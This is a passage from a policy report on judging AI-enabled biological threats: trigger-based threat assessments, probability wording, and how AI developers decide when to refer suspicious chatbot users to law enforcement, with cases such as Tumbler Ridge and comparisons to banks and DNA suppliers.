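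"Confirmed misuse" needs the most careful definition. Anthropic's cases confirmed that scientists linked to states of concern were using its models despite regional blocks, but did not establish their purpose. *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 essay by Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), mentions that Google reported that a user had tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon. That is much better evidence of hostile interest, though it concerns only one person. An agency could use two triggers, one for confirmed use by a worrying actor and one for confirmed hostile purpose, and revise its figures for intent only after the second.

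False alarms take up staff time. Suppose an agency has 20 in a year (an invented figure). Giving each one a full six-week review by the same team would take 120 weeks. If an analyst instead spent a day checking each one, and four of them led to a two-week review of the affected step, the total would be about 12 weeks. A yearly review of everything, with short reviews of single steps in between, is probably best for most agencies. A trigger should commit the agency only to looking again, and the review should be free to leave the estimate unchanged or lower it.

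### Panjabi's three triggers

*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) contains the most specific public proposal. In 2023, H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. If a pandemic was starting, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Panjabi advised waiting because the team had already agreed to treat sustained transmission between people as the signal for action, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases compared with earlier years.

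Panjabi wants the same discipline for AI, with a specific observable event and a specific action agreed in advance. Panjabi thinks the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies leaves them largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. Bill Gates had warned that AI crossed a threshold for biological attack in 2026. Panjabi agreed but pointed out that nothing followed, because nobody had decided what action crossing it should trigger.

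Panjabi proposes three triggers:

- Someone without advanced biological expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to need expert judgement. The paired action is for independent evaluators to red-team models before release.
- Someone orders an AI-generated "sequence of concern" from a DNA supplier, or runs one through an automated laboratory. The paired action is to introduce watermarks and tracing tools for biological design systems, as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, of which Panjabi is a member, has recommended.
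- There is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. The paired action is to expand screening at DNA suppliers, at laboratories that run experiments remotely for customers, and for benchtop machines that make DNA.

These three triggers are much better than one based on a chatbot answering an alarming question, which Panjabi explicitly rejects. All three concern the step from knowledge to physical work, where the evidence of uplift is weakest. But a good trigger must also be clear enough that two analysts with the same evidence would agree on whether it has happened, and it should rarely occur when the danger hasn't grown.

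The first trigger may already have occurred, given AISI's reported findings on novices in the laboratory. But in the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, many novices learned to grow cells with or without AI, so an analyst who looked only at the AI group would have raised a false alarm. The trigger would work better if it required a comparison group and specified the kind of task.

An order for a particular DNA sequence is a clear event, but using it as a trigger could produce many false alarms, because legitimate laboratories study dangerous organisms and increasingly use AI to design what they order. If researchers placed 500 such orders a year and an attacker placed one (these numbers are also invented), 500 of the 501 alarms would be false. Suppliers also usually can't tell whether AI designed a sequence, which is why Panjabi wants watermarks. The trigger would be more useful if it applied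 only when the customer also failed an identity check or had no plausible reason for the order.

Because the third trigger is worded with "proof" and "substantially", it is unlikely to cause false alarms but likely to be met late. Analysts could easily disagree about what counts as substantial. Righetti's numerical threshold for laboratory skill would settle most of these disagreements, but a convincing trial needs hundreds of volunteers and takes several months, and developers might have replaced the model by the time it ends.

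The actions paired with the triggers are needed to detect the triggering events. Nobody would reliably observe the first event without independent testing, or recognise the second without tracing tools. Both measures therefore have to be in place before the triggers, and a government that adopted the scheme would need to pair the triggers with other actions. In the bird flu case, the monitoring already existed. The virus was not spreading between people, so the case shows only that the trigger prevented an unnecessary alarm.

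None of the three triggers concerns intent. Agencies could add one that does, such as reliable intelligence that a violent group has begun recruiting biologists, which developers have no way to observe.

### Who does the work

Britain has created a body for this kind of assessment in MI5, the AI Threat Assessment Centre, which director general Ken McCallum announced on 13 October 2026. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, and is MI5's third centre of this kind, after those for terrorism and state threats. AISI's involvement matters most for biology, because people who test models can now work on the same estimate as people who track plots.

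McCallum said the centre would "separate the bluster from the realities" and give the government "a single version of the truth", so that departments don't offer ministers competing views. A single view is useful when ministers must decide quickly, but it could hide disagreement, which is common in this field, unless the centre also reports minority views.

In the speech, McCallum called biological weapons the most worrying possible misuse of AI, but said this misuse had not yet happened. MI5 has made the more modest finding that terrorists have tried to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) quotes McCallum's concern that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift" if governments fail to put effective guardrails in place. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists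 Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) summarises the fear as terrorists developing bioweapons or even creating new pathogens.

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, told the Guardian that well-resourced groups and states were the more immediate concern, because AI amplifies expertise that people already have. Constantin reports that Lentzos also regards know-how, materials, equipment and delivery as large remaining barriers. Lentzos and McCallum may not disagree much about the technology, since McCallum was describing what could happen if safeguards fail and Lentzos who could benefit now. But a minister who heard only one of them might fund the wrong defence, so an official judgement should always name the actor and the period it covers.

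Blaise Metreweli, chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, told a conference in Doha in December that the service was working to identify risks linked to the development of chemical, biological and autonomous weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *British intelligence warns about AI and Russia* (2026). Metreweli also wanted AI companies to let independent assessors examine models before release.

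In the United States, no single office appears to be responsible for the task. The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment lists weapons of mass destruction among the top concerns for the American homeland and has a separate chapter on AI, but its pages on those weapons don't link them to AI. The National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center has the legal lead on foreign biological threats, but in April Intelligence Online's *Comment le renseignement américain s'attaque au défi des biotechnologies* (2026) reported that it was in its last weeks. The article also reported that the intelligence agencies had begun reorganising to improve their coverage of biological threats and keep up with China's rapid progress in biotechnology.

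The White House has lost and then partly rebuilt its biosecurity expertise. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, summarising a Washington Post investigation from August 2026, reports that about 30 people worked on biological security there at the end of the Biden administration. The Trump administration cut the team, and at times nobody worked solely on the subject. The administration reopened its pandemic preparedness office in the spring, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In August it was also preparing an initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. An official said the administration had been developing policy on AI and biological risks for more than a year.

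These offices can write policy, but that doesn't produce a regular estimate of who might attack and how. If the intelligence agencies assess foreign programmes and DHS assesses risks at home, somebody still has to judge cases that involve both, such as an American extremist using a Chinese open-weight model. Proposals for an American fusion centre are partly meant to fill this gap.

### Putting the judgement into words

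Assessment writers have to express uncertainty in a way that readers will understand. People interpret words like "possible" very differently, so Britain and the United States have official scales that tie certain phrases to ranges of probability. The British scale is the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for government analysts. The American one is in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

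| British term | Probability | American term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
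| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges, which discourages analysts from arguing over a percentage point. The British and American scales are similar enough to cause mistakes. A British analyst would describe a 42 percent chance as a "realistic possibility", but an American would call it "unlikely". Allies who exchange assessments should therefore include the numbers.

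Both scales are too coarse for rare disasters. Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of a lone-actor epidemic rose sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 percent, once AI crossed two thresholds, but a British analyst would have to call both figures a "remote chance". The lower figure is below the bottom of the American scale. For biological attacks, an agency should give the official term, a number with a range, and the size of the change since the last assessment.

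Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate are. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but might put the chance of a biological attack at 1 percent with low confidence, meaning that one new report could change the figure a lot. Under the American directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers tend to merge them. Readers can easily take "low confidence in a remote chance" to mean that they don't need to worry.

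An assessment should also record dissent. In the 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed in writing with the view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the bureau turned out to be right. A written dissent is most useful when it identifies the disputed evidence or assumption, because readers then know what information would settle the disagreement.

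### A model from cyber security

*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in May 2025, is a good public model. It opens with six key judgements, uses the official probability terms throughout, and covers a stated period. It also assesses different types of attacker separately. It forecast that, in the near term, only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while novice criminals would gain some ability from a low base.

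NCSC stated one judgement together with its main assumption. If defences lag behind or stay the same, there is a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. Readers can check whether defences kept up, and discount the judgement if they did. NCSC also judged what would probably not happen. For example, it considered advanced attacks that are fully automated from start to finish unlikely up to 2027. AI agents have improved a great deal since May 2025, so that judgement needs an event trigger as well as an end date.

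A biological assessment could copy this structure, but it would need to add confidence ratings, any dissent, and a list of the developments that would change its conclusions. The NCSC document includes none of these, though it warns that technical surprise is likely. Five of its six key judgements contain the phrase "almost certainly", partly because they make broad claims that almost any outcome would satisfy, such as that AI will continue to make elements of cyber intrusion more effective. Biological attacks are also too rare for analysts to check their forecasts against experience, as they can with cyber attacks.

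### A specimen judgement

The following example uses invented evidence about an unnamed country. The country's centre had put the chance of a serious attack by a small group at 1 in 300 over two years. It then received results from two trials and checked them against police intelligence.

> The centre judges that there is a remote chance, about 1 in 100, that a small group without state support will carry out a biological attack that kills more than 100 people in this country in the next two years. The plausible range is 1 in 400 to 1 in 25. The central estimate is three times the previous one because, in trials, AI raised the share of non-specialists who wrote a workable plan from 40 to 60 percent, and the share who completed a harmless laboratory exercise from 6 to 12 percent. Police have seen no rise in the number of groups interested in such an attack. The centre has low confidence in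 this estimate because the participants were volunteers with no hostile purpose, and there is little intelligence on what violent groups intend. The centre also assumes that DNA suppliers will continue to screen orders. The national police dissent and put the chance at about 1 in 150, because they believe that any group able to complete the laboratory work could already have planned an attack without AI. The centre would raise its estimate if an open-weight model matched the one in the trials, or if a violent group recruited a trained biologist, and would lower it if a larger trial found no benefit in laboratory work. It will review the whole assessment in twelve months.

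Planning became 1.5 times as likely to succeed and laboratory work twice as likely, so the total tripled. The police accept only the second increase, which doubles the original 1 in 300 to 1 in 150. Readers can see that the dispute is about whether the same people tend to pass both steps, and that a trial following volunteers through both could help resolve it. The limit of 100 deaths and the two-year period also let readers check later whether the event happened, although two years without it would prove very little about a 1 percent chance.

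### When the warning affects the threat

A published judgement can change the behaviour it describes. NTI's essay argues that perceptions of AI, more than its actual capabilities, may drive states towards biological weapons. Paxton argues that a state's intent comes from its larger goals, such as security, prestige or regime survival, and can change when those goals or the strategic environment change.

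The argument then draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that leaders respond more to their interpretation of ambiguous signals than to objective facts. They usually assume the worst, and suspicion in one area of a rivalry spreads to others. American politicians and AI executives talk about keeping a lead in AI and shutting China out, while prominent people warn that the same technology could end humanity. China's leaders could see this as a threat and might then reconsider whether the United States would seek biological weapons. Each country's defensive measures would look aggressive to the other, which political scientists call the security dilemma, and an arms race could follow.

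Paxton offers this as a possibility and gives no evidence that China has changed its policy. The weakest step in the argument is from general suspicion to biological weapons in particular. These weapons are slow and unpredictable compared with others, as Paxton acknowledges, so a state that feared American AI might sensibly spend on AI or missiles instead. But even a small chance of a large state programme matters, and analysts who study only what models can do would miss this route. They therefore have reason to include other governments' beliefs in the threat model and to review the assessment when those beliefs change.

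Defensive plans can send the same kind of signal. *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a US Army strategy that aims to make the Army able to fight and win in a "bio-contested environment" by 2035. Protecting soldiers is legitimate, and preparing for an attack is different from predicting one. A suspicious government could still wonder why an army wants to operate where biological weapons are in use. The Army could reduce that suspicion by explaining which protective measures it is buying.

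Perceptions matter for individuals and small groups too. Righetti assumes that more people attempt an attack when they expect it to work, and a headline could create that expectation as easily as an AI model could. If a public warning doubled the number of attempts but also led companies to adopt safeguards that halved each attempt's chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks would stay the same. Nobody has measured whether warnings have an effect anywhere near that large, and secrecy has drawbacks too, because laboratories, DNA suppliers and legislators won't act on a danger they haven't heard about.

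Agencies can limit these effects when they warn the public by saying which barriers remain as well as which have weakened, and by not describing a country's dual-use research as a weapons programme unless they have separate evidence of its purpose. McCallum partly did the first by saying in the speech that AI-aided biological weapons had not yet appeared. Governments can also combine warnings with offers that a rival could accept. The Brussels Times reports that Metreweli called cooperation with China essential and suggested that countries could still agree on incident reporting, testing and emergency procedures.

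## Referring a suspicious user to law enforcement

In a user referral, a developer reports a particular user or account to the authorities. The developer may have to act within hours, while an agency can revise a threat assessment over weeks. A mistaken referral could also lead to a wrongful arrest, unlike a wrong figure in an assessment. Most publicly described referrals involve shootings, stalking and threats rather than biology. A developer would use much the same procedure for a suspected biological plot, with a few steps changed.

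### Flags and human review

The procedure begins with software that looks for dangerous activity. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the tools used on ChatGPT include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with a database of known ones). The developer has to choose what these tools flag. A filter for technical content will flag virologists, and one for violent language will flag novelists and people who are venting. For biology, the most useful signal is probably a user who talks about hurting people and also asks for help with a relevant step. A filter that requires both will miss a careful plotter who never mentions harm, though in that case the conversation alone would give police little to act on.

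The developer also has to decide how much text the software judges at once. Single messages are easy to scan, but OpenAI points out that a message can look harmless alone and still belong to a worrying pattern across several conversations. To find such patterns, a company has to keep and connect more of each user's history. This gives users less privacy, and the company can't do it for customers whose conversations it doesn't store.

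Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context. At OpenAI, they can dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to rate the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. They can judge whether someone sounds dangerous, but a biological case also needs a biologist to judge whether the plan makes sense and whether ordinary research would explain it.

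Reviewers are also scarce. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 10 are planning a serious attack (these numbers are invented). Its detector catches 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags one in 100,000 other users. It will flag 9 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people. More than 99 percent of the flagged users are innocent, even though the detector rarely makes mistakes, because innocent users outnumber plotters by about ten million to one.

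Human review improves this a great deal. If reviewers pass on 90 percent of the real plotters and 1 percent of the false flags, the police receive about 8 true referrals and 10 false ones. The software has missed one plotter and a reviewer has dismissed another. Small changes to the assumptions have large effects:

| Assumption changed | True referrals | False referrals | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
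| None | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Only one user is a plotter | 0.8 | 10 | 7% |
| The detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 | 8.1 | 100 | 7% |
| Reviewers pass on 5% of false flags | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| Reviewers pass on 50% of true flags and 0.1% of false ones | 4.5 | 1 | 82% |

In the last row, the police waste very little time, but more than half of the plotters go unreported. A developer that advertises the accuracy of its referrals may therefore be making too few.

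The number of false referrals also depends on whether the error rate applies to users or to conversations. If each of the 100 million users has 100 conversations a year, and the detector wrongly flags one conversation in 100,000, it produces 100,000 false flags a year, which lead to 1,000 false referrals after review. Many of those flags would fall on the same people, such as researchers who ask about pathogens every day. A developer can reduce the problem by recording which users it has already cleared, as long as the clearances expire.

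Reviewers may pass on far more of the false flags than the 1 percent in the example. They mostly read the same text that the software analyzed, so a conversation ambiguous enough to be flagged wrongly may well mislead them too.

### The decision to refer

A written threshold sets out when the company will contact the authorities. Without one, the decision depends on who is on shift, and reviewers have no standard to judge it by afterwards. Most thresholds are based on how believable the threat is, how soon an attack might happen and how serious the harm would be.

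OpenAI has broadened its published test for referring users to the police. In August 2025, Al-Sibai of the news site Futurism quoted the company as saying it "may refer" a case involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Many users were furious to learn that staff might read their conversations and call the police. By April 2026, OpenAI said it does contact the police if a user's chats point to an "imminent and credible risk" to other people, even if the user has not mentioned a target, a means or a time.

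Anthropic has been less specific, saying in its September 2026 misuse report that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Brinsa (2026), a consultant, complains in the blog post *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company has published no threshold for reporting users to the police.

Anthropic's practice suggests a low threshold for reporting threats against the company. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) found at least nine police reports this year about threats to Anthropic's staff and offices. Five concerned threats that users had typed to Claude, and the company gave police identifying details even when its security staff doubted that the threat was credible.

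Under its general policy on government requests, Google may give an agency information if it reasonably believes that doing so could prevent death or serious physical harm. The policy covers all Google services and was not written specifically for conversations with the Gemini chatbot.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | "Where appropriate" | Reasonable belief that disclosure could prevent death or serious physical harm |
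| Where the test appears | A policy on violence and ChatGPT | A report on past misuse of Claude | A policy on government requests for all services |
| Must the user name a target, means and time? | No | Not stated | Not stated |

Imminence is a poor test for reporting a possible biological attack, though it is sensible for a shooting, which someone can carry out the same afternoon. Righetti estimated that most of the few novices who might succeed at a biological attack today would need at least six months, so a company that waited until an attack was imminent might not report the user until most of the preparation was done. OpenAI did not report the users it banned for asking about poisons and biological weapons.

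A developer could instead ask whether waiting would lose a good chance to prevent the attack. It could also accept a lower probability when the possible harm is greater. A 2 percent chance of an attack that might kill thousands of people deserves a referral more than a 2 percent chance of a fistfight. The drawback is that the developer would refer more innocent biologists to the police. In doubtful cases, it could describe the problem to a specialist unit in general terms, without identifying the user, and ask whether the unit wants a referral.

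### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, six of the victims were under 14. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its automated systems flagged conversations that described gun violence scenarios.

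Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police in June 2025 but decided that the shooter's account did not meet its threshold. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The shooter then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public.

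In the letter, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and keep refining its criteria with the Canadian government. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account to police under its newer, more flexible criteria.

But the letter dates the work on those criteria to "several months ago". OpenAI could therefore have reviewed cases it had recently declined to refer under the stricter rule, and the letter does not mention any such review. Other developers could easily adopt one. Whenever a company loosens its threshold, it should review cases from the past year that fell just short of the old one.

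Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had eight months to act, but they might have found no grounds to. Other people presumably describe similar scenarios to chatbots without hurting anyone. A coroner's inquest will consider the role of AI, how the shooter obtained weapons, and what mental health care is available in remote areas, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

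The province also announced in September that it was suing OpenAI in California over the failure to notify police, according to Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026). In the same month, The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported that the attorney general had asked the federal government to make AI companies accountable under criminal law. The provincial privacy commissioner, who is investigating separately, ordered OpenAI to produce documents. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company asked a court in October to review that order.

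The main federal proposal is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The first-reading text published by the Parliament of Canada would not require chatbot companies to call the police. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a human. Companies would also have to tell a regulator what criteria, "if any", they use for notifying police, how many notifications they made and which agencies they notified. The government could add measures by regulation. The bill was before a parliamentary committee in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts changes to it.

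An interruption might help someone in a crisis, but it would mostly warn a person methodically planning a biological attack to use a different model.

### What the law allows

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing them. Under an emergency exception, a provider may give a government agency the relevant messages and account records if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider may do this on its own initiative or when police ask, but the exception does not oblige it to disclose anything.

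Outside an emergency, investigators generally need legal process to obtain user data. They can use a subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval, to get basic details such as a user's name and login times. Other records may require a court order, and providers insist on a search warrant for conversations. OpenAI's policy on government requests makes these distinctions (OpenAI, 2026). Police who make an emergency request must explain why they have no time to obtain legal process and how the data would help avert the danger.

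Police make few emergency requests for data. OpenAI received 10 in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. Its *Trust & transparency* page shows 28 for the first half of 2026. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The periods differ, but OpenAI seems to contact police about dangerous situations much more often than they contact it.

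The emergency exception is easier to apply to a user who threatens to attack a school tomorrow than to one who might be able to make a pathogen next year. In the second case, a developer may have to argue that delay is itself dangerous, or describe its concern without sharing user data and leave the agency to seek a warrant. Congress also wrote the Act for services that carry or store people's messages, and lawyers disagree about how well it fits conversations with an AI model.

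In Britain, the main limit on voluntary disclosure is data protection law, which allows companies to share personal data to prevent crime or respond to an emergency. Unlike US law, the Terrorism Act 2000 also makes it an offence for people to fail, without a reasonable excuse, to report information that they know or believe might help prevent a terrorist attack. A reviewer in London who was convinced that a user was planning such an attack could therefore break the law by not reporting it. Most police requests about British ChatGPT users go to OpenAI's American company, and a US–UK agreement lets British authorities send some orders directly to American providers.

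The European Union's data protection law treats reporting a possible crime or a threat to public security as a legitimate interest of a company. Its Digital Services Act goes further by requiring a company that hosts users' content to inform the authorities promptly if it learns anything that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

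OpenAI serves users in the EU through an Irish company, and under OpenAI's policy, police from other member states must request data through mutual legal assistance, which can be slow. Since August 2026, EU rules have given authorities in most member states a faster route, letting them order a provider in another member state to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency.

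### Choosing an agency and writing the report

Local police can reach a dangerous person fastest, and may already know them. But few local forces employ anyone who could understand a virology protocol. In the United States, the FBI has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction in each field office, so it is a better first contact for a suspected biological plot. The FBI can then ask local officers to visit the person. If a user appears to work for a foreign government, as in the cases Anthropic published in September, police may be unable to act, and an intelligence agency is likely to be more useful.

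When the user lives abroad, the developer can contact the foreign police directly or go through its own country's authorities. Rijo describes a case in which OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The direct contacts that OpenAI promised Canada should save time. But in a country where police persecute dissidents, a direct report could do great harm, and going through the developer's own authorities gives them a chance to stop it.

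The Brazilian case also shows that the contents of a report matter. Police accused the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being conditionally released. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today reporting, describes a similar case in Florida. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend. Federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of his messages, again without ChatGPT's replies. A deputy concluded that the messages showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. Officers then visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of threatening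 and harassing messages he had sent her. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges in a deal that avoided a conviction, and he received eight years' probation.

With the woman's screenshots as evidence, the Florida case did not depend on the ChatGPT conversation. A biological case may have no such evidence at first, so the model's replies matter more. An agency needs them to judge whether the model provided real uplift, which steps the user can now attempt and whether the model encouraged the idea. Sharing the replies invades the user's privacy and might spread dangerous instructions, which are good reasons to limit who sees them. A company may also prefer to leave them out of a referral because they show that its model helped. It is probably best to send both sides of the conversation through a secure channel to a small number of specialists.

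The report should also separate facts from the reviewer's opinion. The agency needs the dates and the evidence connecting the account to a named person, since that person may share the account with others. It also needs the relevant passages in full, because a few alarming sentences taken from two months of messages can make an innocent user seem dangerous. The reviewer should explain why the case met the threshold and mention any innocent explanation they could not rule out.

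Developers also have to decide when to ban the account. An immediate ban stops the help but warns the user, who can then delete evidence or move to another model. Leaving the account open for a few days gives police time to act, and the model can keep refusing dangerous requests meanwhile. If police ask the company to keep monitoring the user for them, the monitoring may be subject to constitutional limits on searches by private firms.

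### Keeping records and learning the outcome

Conversations can disappear before an investigator obtains a warrant. OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days if an American agency asks, and will extend that once by another 90. It warns that it may not keep the records without such a request. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. Even if police had asked it to preserve the account's data then, and had later extended the request, the protection would have run out in December, about two months before the shooting.

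A developer should therefore preserve the evidence itself whenever it makes a referral, and for longer than 180 days if the case is biological. It could keep evidence from cases that narrowly missed the threshold for a shorter time. Bill C-34 would make social media companies keep violent extremist content for a year after removing it, and then destroy it unless a court order or a police demand required otherwise. The bill's sections on chatbots contain no equivalent requirement. Deleting the evidence after a fixed period seems a reasonable compromise, because keeping permanent files on people who were never charged would be a serious intrusion.

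After referring a user to police, the developer needs to learn what happened. Otherwise it cannot tell whether its reviewers are passing on 1 percent or 20 percent of false flags. Police have good reasons not to discuss an investigation, but after six months they could send a short code showing whether they found no concern, already knew the person, or took action. That would be enough for the developer to compare outcomes with its reviewers' original ratings.

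Much less information is public. OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo points out that the company supported this with links to two news stories. It did not say how many referrals led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing any of those figures. Bill C-34 would at least require the number of referrals and the agencies' names, but that would not show how many referrals were right.

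### Banks, child protection and DNA suppliers

Other industries have reported suspicious customers for decades. American banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect involve crime. They can face penalties for failing to report, and the law protects them from lawsuits over the reports they file, so they have a strong incentive to file when in doubt. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

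In 2017, 19 banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry lobby group, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of the reports, so roughly one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. The group wanted lighter rules, and its figure leaves out investigators who search the reports without telling the bank. But the Government Accountability Office also found in 2019 that agencies did not regularly tell banks how useful their reports were.

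The American CyberTipline receives reports of child sexual abuse material. Companies must report material they become aware of but have no duty to look for it. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit, reviews the reports and sends them to police. It received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the fall came from a change that let companies combine reports about the same widely shared material. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. In an earlier report on child safety, OpenAI explained that its count includes supplementary reports and it may report the same user or image several times.

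Researchers at Stanford University reported in 2024 that an estimated 5 to 8 percent of reports to the CyberTipline, the US hotline for online child sexual exploitation, led to arrests. Police told them that many reports lacked the detail needed to pick out the urgent ones. Yet these reports are easier to assess than a suspicious conversation, because the material itself is usually illegal and software can recognise known images. Even so, companies sometimes report innocent people. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor, and Google reported him. Police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

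DNA suppliers are the closest comparison in biology. Since 2010, US government guidance has asked them to screen the sequence and the customer, and to ask about the intended use if something looks wrong. If the answers don't resolve the concern, the supplier should contact the FBI's local coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. The guidance also recommends keeping records for at least eight years. The FBI does not regularly publish how many reports it receives, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reports help catch anyone or how many customers are wrongly suspected.

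A DNA supplier usually knows the customer's institution and delivery address and can hold the order while it asks questions, whereas a chatbot company often has only an email address. The company could still ask questions before referring a user to law enforcement, at least for business and university customers. A laboratory's safety officer could quickly explain a strange request, although calling would be a mistake if the laboratory itself were the threat.

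### Duty or discretion

All the American and Canadian referrals described here were voluntary, so whether a message leads to a police visit might depend on which chatbot the user typed it into. Companies also have reasons not to report, since review costs money and users dislike being watched. A legal duty to report would make companies more consistent and would protect those that want to report but fear the reaction.

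The banks' experience shows that a badly designed duty to report could lead companies to refer many more innocent people. In the invented example, reviewers sent police about 8 true referrals and 10 false ones. Suppose a new law punishes companies for every plot they fail to report, and frightened reviewers start passing on 99 percent of the true flags and 20 percent of the false ones. The police now receive about 9 true referrals and 200 false ones. They learn of less than one extra plot, while about 190 more innocent people are reported, and officers may take longer to reach the real plotters.

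The wording of the duty would matter as much as the penalty. Bill C-34's disclosure rules use the test of "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will cause death or serious injury, which is much broader than OpenAI's test. If Parliament required companies to report everyone who met it, they could end up reporting many people who are merely angry.

Critics think even the present bill goes too far. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that chatbot companies would have to monitor everything to know when to interrupt a conversation. OpenAI already scans ChatGPT conversations, so the bill would change less there than the criticism suggests, but it would matter more for services that promise not to monitor conversations.

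Courts could also create something like a duty without new legislation. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The comparison with chatbot companies is loose, because they have millions of users and have never examined them. But if British Columbia wins its lawsuit in California, other developers will probably refer more cases to avoid being sued, regardless of their written thresholds.

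For biological threats, a narrow duty to report users looks better than a broad one or complete discretion. It could apply only when a human reviewer has concluded that a user wants to cause serious harm and has sought help with a concrete step towards it. Reports would go to one specialist unit, and the law would protect reviewers who made an honest mistake, whether by reporting a harmless user or by failing to report a dangerous one. Like the CyberTipline rules, the duty would not require companies to search for cases. A company could therefore avoid having to report by not looking, though a separate requirement to publish its detection methods and referral counts could partly address this. Companies would still use their own judgement in less clear cases, including most strange questions about viruses.

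## Reporting model capabilities and safety incidents to government

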